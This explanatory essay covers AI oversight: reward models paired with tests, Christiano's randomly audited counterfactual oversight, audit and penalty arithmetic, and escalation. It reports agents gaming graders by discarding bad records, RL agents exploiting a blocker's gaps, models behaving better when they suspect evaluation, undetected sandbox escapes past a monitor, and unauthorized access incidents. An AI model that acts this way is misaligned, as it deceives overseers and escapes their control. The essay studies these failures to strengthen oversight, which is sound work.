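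Comparing A and B can't show which weakness caused the collapse, since B was worse in both respects. Their training data also differed in several ways. Each learned from 20,000 examples, but A's came from several sources and coding models and included two successes for every failure. B's came from a single source and included one success for every four failures.

More training data improved the predictor's calibration. A version trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at choosing the best attempt as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a failure that the predictor scored far too high. Choosing among attempts therefore puts the same kind of pressure on the predictor as training does, but less of it.

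The developers got the best results by combining the finished reward model with real tests. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus the predicted score, a finished attempt that failed them earned only the predicted score, and an unfinished one earned the predicted score minus 0.5. Since the predicted score is between 0 and 1, no failed attempt could earn more than one that passed. The predictor therefore affected the ranking only among attempts with the same test result, which would have earned identical rewards from the tests alone.

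An agent trained with this combined reward solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. Training on the predicted score alone produced faster progress at first but weaker results later, which the developers attribute to errors in the predictions. An agent trained with another, poorly calibrated reward model, which had learned from only 5,000 examples, scored 15.0% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The finished reward model alone produced a score of 31.3%, and the combined reward 32.5%. The three-point gain over tests alone on SWE-bench Verified therefore came from adding a good predictor to the oversight process, which still required running the tests on every attempt.

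## How often must the real process still be run?

The best reward in *SWE-RM* came from running real tests on every attempt. When a full review takes an expert an hour, a developer can't review every case and has to decide how small a share to review and how to choose those cases.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the proposals for debate and iterated amplification, argues in *Human in counterfactual loop* that the share could be tiny. People usually distinguish systems that act without supervision, systems that do what a person tells them, and systems that act while a person watches and can override them. Christiano adds an arrangement in which the system almost never asks anyone but behaves as if it always did. Each time it needs a judgment:

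1. The system tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. On heads, it consults a person and gives her the relevant context. Her feedback may arrive long after the decision.
3. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. Either way, it predicts what she would say if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction.

If each output had a 0.001% chance of review, a training run with 5.3 million outputs, like DeepSeek's, would need about 53 hour-long reviews. At 1%, it would need 53,000, or about 27 working years. Christiano wouldn't lower the probability to zero, because reviewers need practice and the predictor needs examples. He expects a sophisticated predictor to need few examples, since it can learn about people from other sources. For instance, a request to "please be careful with those boxes" is evidence that the speaker would object to a plan that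 involves dropping them.

Christiano also thinks the prediction may be better than a real person's quick decision. Because consultations are rare, a person can spend days on each one, or a committee can deliberate, and the system can immediately predict the judgment they would reach. He suggests testing this by recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether the AI or a hurried person better predicts the result.

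The argument works best if the person reasons from the same material as the predictor. Christiano concludes that, with a strong predictor, any failure either comes from a wrong prediction or would also have happened under human oversight. He adds that good enough predictors will exist by the time AI is broadly human-level, because predicting a person doesn't require superhuman ability. But if the reviewer opens the migrated database, which the predictor doesn't see, even the best predictor will be wrong about the 50 failures hidden among the 950 clean reports.

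### Why a coin should choose the cases

New work may differ from the cases a predictor learned from, and the predictor may have picked up a pattern that held only in those cases. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes training continuously on a random sample of current cases, drawn after the system has acted on them. If the system can't predict which cases will be drawn, no feature can distinguish the sampled cases from the rest except by chance, so good behavior on the sample has to extend to the other cases. He considers this overkill for most purposes, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure source of random numbers for it.

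A few dozen such audits would clearly expose the agents that learned to discard bad records. Their reports still score 0.947, but about half of their migrations fail a full review.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, accepted a claim of this kind only if missing the previous 99 questions doesn't change the person's behavior. A reviewer who reads every migration report might notice that five agents this week used the same odd phrase about "normalizing" records. If she reads one report in a hundred, she will probably miss the pattern, and the predictor learns to imitate a less informed reviewer than the one it replaced.

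### The same design in work on oracles

Other researchers arrived at this scheme while working on a different problem, self-fulfilling predictions. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If investors trust an oracle that predicts a fall in a company's shares, they may sell and cause the fall. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when an "erasure event" has hidden its answer from everyone. It therefore learns to predict what happens when nobody reads the answer, and it cannot increase its reward by influencing readers.

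Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that this amounts to Christiano's scheme, with an erasure marking a case that the developer has drawn for training. Dai stresses that the oracle's answer must not influence the label used to score it, so an auditor should reach her verdict without seeing the predicted one. She also has to carry out the audit in full. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* notes that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work yields useful answers only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The paper also warns against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then learn to predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't consult another company's verdict predictor.

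*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but a developer who used it for oversight would have no audits to compare the predictions with.

Dai listed several problems that random selection doesn't solve, and the replies focused on whether training produces a system that really aims to predict well. Alex Turner objected that a physical computer calculates the score, so a system aiming for a good score might tamper with it. Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't optimize for tampering. He considered the danger a problem of "inner alignment", which means getting a trained model to pursue the goal it was trained on. Dai noted that a model whose goal is accurate prediction and one whose goal is a high recorded score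 behave identically until tampering becomes possible, so training on their behavior can't distinguish them. Evan Hubinger added that a model may develop goals about future cases even if training never rewards this, perhaps because such models are simpler or easier to find.

Random audits offer little protection here. A system that behaves well until a rare opportunity arrives will pass every audit before then.

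### How many audits it takes to find a failure

Suppose a developer audits each case with probability *p*, and a share *f* of cases are failures that an audit would recognize. The chance that a given case is both a failure and audited is *pf*. If cases are independent, the chance that *n* of them include no audited failure is

(1 − *pf*)ⁿ

The table uses an audit rate of 1% and 10,000 cases, which means about 100 audits.

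| Failure rate | Expected failures | Chance that the audits find none | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99% | About 30,000 |

If a fraction *f* of cases fail, it takes roughly 3/*f* audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one of 10,000 cases fails, that is 30,000 audits, three times the number of cases. After a hundred audits without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%, so up to about 300 of the 10,000 cases could still be failures.

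The calculation covers only failures that the audit can detect. If reviewers never check the date column, they will miss garbled dates at any audit rate. An audit done afterwards also doesn't prevent the failure it finds. At an audit rate of 1%, 99 out of 100 bad migrations go live without anyone opening the files.

### A predictor that replaced the overseer

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a scheme in which a person oversees only the first part of training. They wanted an agent to learn Atari games by trial and error without ever causing a "catastrophe", meaning a move its overseer considered unacceptable. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe move and the agent received a penalty. An image classifier called the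 Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set its threshold to miss fewer dangerous moves, accepting that it would also block some safe ones.

In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the agent mastered the game without causing one. The same Blocker stopped other agents every time they tried to enter that area, including one that had previously been rewarded for doing so. The method also prevented all catastrophes in Space Invaders, where the agent was not supposed to shoot its own barriers.

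The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. Agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat this level, which earns more points than the harder second level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training examples apparently hadn't prepared it for this position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

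The Blocker saw the same screen as the person, so missing evidence can't explain the failure. It had learned an imperfect rule, and the agent found the exception during training. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001 but never reached zero. Without oversight, it was 0.005.

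Continued audits could have caught the first failure with little human effort, even if only a person could have recognized a death. At 0.002 deaths per frame, about 1,500 randomly chosen frames have a 95% chance of including at least one death. The overseer needed 0.8 seconds per frame, so checking them would have taken 20 minutes. At the lower rate of 0.0001, the same check would take almost seven hours.

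Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time for training a Blocker as

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours of human oversight (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples). It was this quick because the untrained agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it made only about one attempt in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock. Gathering enough examples to imitate an overseer therefore takes longer when the system being overseen behaves better.

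A developer can reduce the labeling needed by choosing which agent produces the examples. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, collected them from an agent that planned its moves with a learned model of its surroundings. With 1,000 labeled steps in a small island world, their blocker caught all the dangerous moves in a test set, compared with 96% for one trained on an ordinary agent's moves. Their full system still drove into the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 times for the ordinary agent with a blocker.

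### How large a penalty deters a shortcut?

If audits are rare, a developer can try to make up for it with a heavier penalty. Let S be an agent's average reward for a shortcut that nobody catches, and H its average reward for honest work. Let *d* be the chance that an audit exposes the shortcut, so that the chance of getting caught is *pd*. If getting caught lowers the reward by D, the shortcut earns S − *pd*D on average. It is worse than honest work if

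D > (S − H) / *pd*

For the migration agents, discarding bad records earns a reward of 0.947 and logging errors earns 0.895, a difference of about 0.053. Half of the migrations with discarded records fail, so we assume an audit exposes discarding half the time. At an audit rate of 1%, the reward in exposed cases has to drop by more than 10.5, to below −9.6, to outweigh the advantage of discarding. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the largest possible drop is 0.947, and the developer has to audit more than 11% of cases. An audit that also detected discarding in migrations that didn't fail would halve the required drop and the required audit rate.

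In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano recommends giving honest behavior a nearly maximal reward and detected manipulation a very low one. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, honest work earns 0.99, and manipulation earns −1 if caught and 1 if not. Manipulation then has a lower expected reward than honest work once the chance of getting caught exceeds 0.5%. If honest work earned only 0.5, that chance would have to exceed 25%. To keep honest rewards high, Christiano suggests asking an AI for a better alternative and giving full credit to any action nearly as good as that alternative.

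Some training methods limit how much a penalty can deter. DeepSeek's, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If fifteen outputs in a group of sixteen earn the same reward and one is penalized, the penalized output's adjusted score is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty was 10 or 10,000. A developer using such a method has to raise the audit rate instead of the penalty.

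Learned agents may also fail to respond as the formula assumes. Saunders and colleagues penalized catastrophes without blocking them in Pong and Road Runner. The penalty was larger than anything the agents could earn by playing well, but they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, a trained agent under the Blocker still attempted one about once in a hundred episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned learning off and had the agent always choose its most likely move. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were once it no longer experienced them. Those were small networks from 2017, whereas a language model can respond to an announcement of audits before any penalty arrives, as the model in Ghosh's experiments did. Still, if a deterrent works through training, penalties may have to keep occurring for it to last.

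### Can a system tell that it is being checked?

If cases are chosen at random after the work is finished, an agent can't tell while working which ones will be checked. But many checks on AI systems use specially built test cases, and newer models often suspect that they are being tested.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. In 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the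 evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found awareness of a test shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but published little about the size or direction of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who relied on tests that Fable 5.2 could recognize this easily would underestimate its rate of forbidden shortcuts by a factor of almost five.

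Evaluations can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. A false description shifted its success rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

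More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real ones, though that was in April, before the release of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. It is safer to audit real work and randomly select the cases afterwards. For the migration, the developer would have to preserve the state of both databases for every case until the selection. If it backs up only the cases it plans to audit, an agent that notices a backup running can tell that the case will be audited.

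### Sending doubtful cases to full review

Most of the work checked in random audits is sound. Escalation is meant to focus checking on cases where the predictor is unsure or the stakes are high.

Judges that abstain can do well on ordinary cases. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), an inexpensive LLM judge estimates its own confidence and passes uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, which may also abstain. The method sets its confidence thresholds on a sample of human verdicts to keep agreement with people above a chosen level. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, it guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the cases. Wu and colleagues' hybrid judge similarly reasons only when its fast verdict is uncertain, and the VeriCUA judge learned when to stop investigating. But a threshold set on past cases guarantees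 agreement only on similar cases, and training a system against the judge changes the cases the judge has to decide.

In the migration example, every score is either 0 or 0.947, so a rule that escalates uncertain cases, those scoring between 0.2 and 0.8, never applies. After agents start discarding records, the rule still escalates nothing, and the hidden failures are all among the reports that look most ordinary.

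A rule based on stakes works better. One in 19 clean reports misses a failure. If a full review reliably catches these failures, reviewing every clean report is worthwhile when a bad migration costs more than 19 times as much as a review. At $200 per review, the threshold is $3,800. For medical records, the developer should probably review every migration, however good the predictor is.

A capable agent may also be able to make a harmful action look ordinary. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.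 This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

According to Saunders and colleagues, a rule that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it has to block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching. In some settings, it can hold back any unfamiliar action until a person has looked at it. A company could do this with migrations if it accepted some delay, but only if the rule can detect what is unfamiliar.

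Escalation works better when failures leave a known trace. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Random audits would have been very unlikely to find four incidents among so many transcripts. But an earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered that set while collecting transcripts for METR, not because a score had marked it as doubtful.

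### Correcting an estimated pass rate

Audits that are too few to find every failure can still show how far the predictor is off on average. The method is called prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper of that name by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. For a pass rate, the estimate is

average prediction over all cases + average of (verdict − prediction) over the audited cases

Suppose agents carry out 10,000 migrations after becoming careless. The predictor assigns a score of 0 to the 500 reports with visible failures and 0.947 to the other 9,500, for an average of 0.900. The developer audits 400 migrations at random and finds that 318 are sound, a rate of 0.795. By chance, 22 of the 400 have visible failures rather than the expected 20, so their average prediction is slightly lower, at 0.895. The correction is 0.795 − 0.895 = −0.100, so the estimated pass rate is 0.900 − 0.100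 = 0.800.

The predictor was far too optimistic, but the estimate is sound because the audits measure that error directly. Using the predictor reduces the 95% margin of error from 4.0 percentage points to about 3.5, which would otherwise have taken about 114 more audits. A more accurate predictor would reduce the number of audits needed further. If the variance of its errors were 0.04 instead of 0.127, 100 audits with the predictor would be about as precise as 400 without it. A predictor whose scores were unrelated to the verdicts would make the estimate less precise, so a later version of the method multiplies the predictions by a weight that can shrink to zero.

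The estimate gives the pass rate that the full review would report for all 10,000 cases, so it reflects any mistakes the reviewers share. It doesn't identify which unaudited migrations are bad.

It also depends on random selection. If the developer reviews half of the doubtful reports and 1% of the rest, doubtful reports will be overrepresented among the reviewed cases, and a simple average will make the agents look worse than they are. The developer can correct this by weighting each reviewed case by one over its chance of selection, so that a doubtful report counts as 2 cases and an ordinary one as 100. Weighting can't correct for a group that had no chance of selection, so a developer who escalates doubtful cases still has to audit some of the reports that look ordinary.
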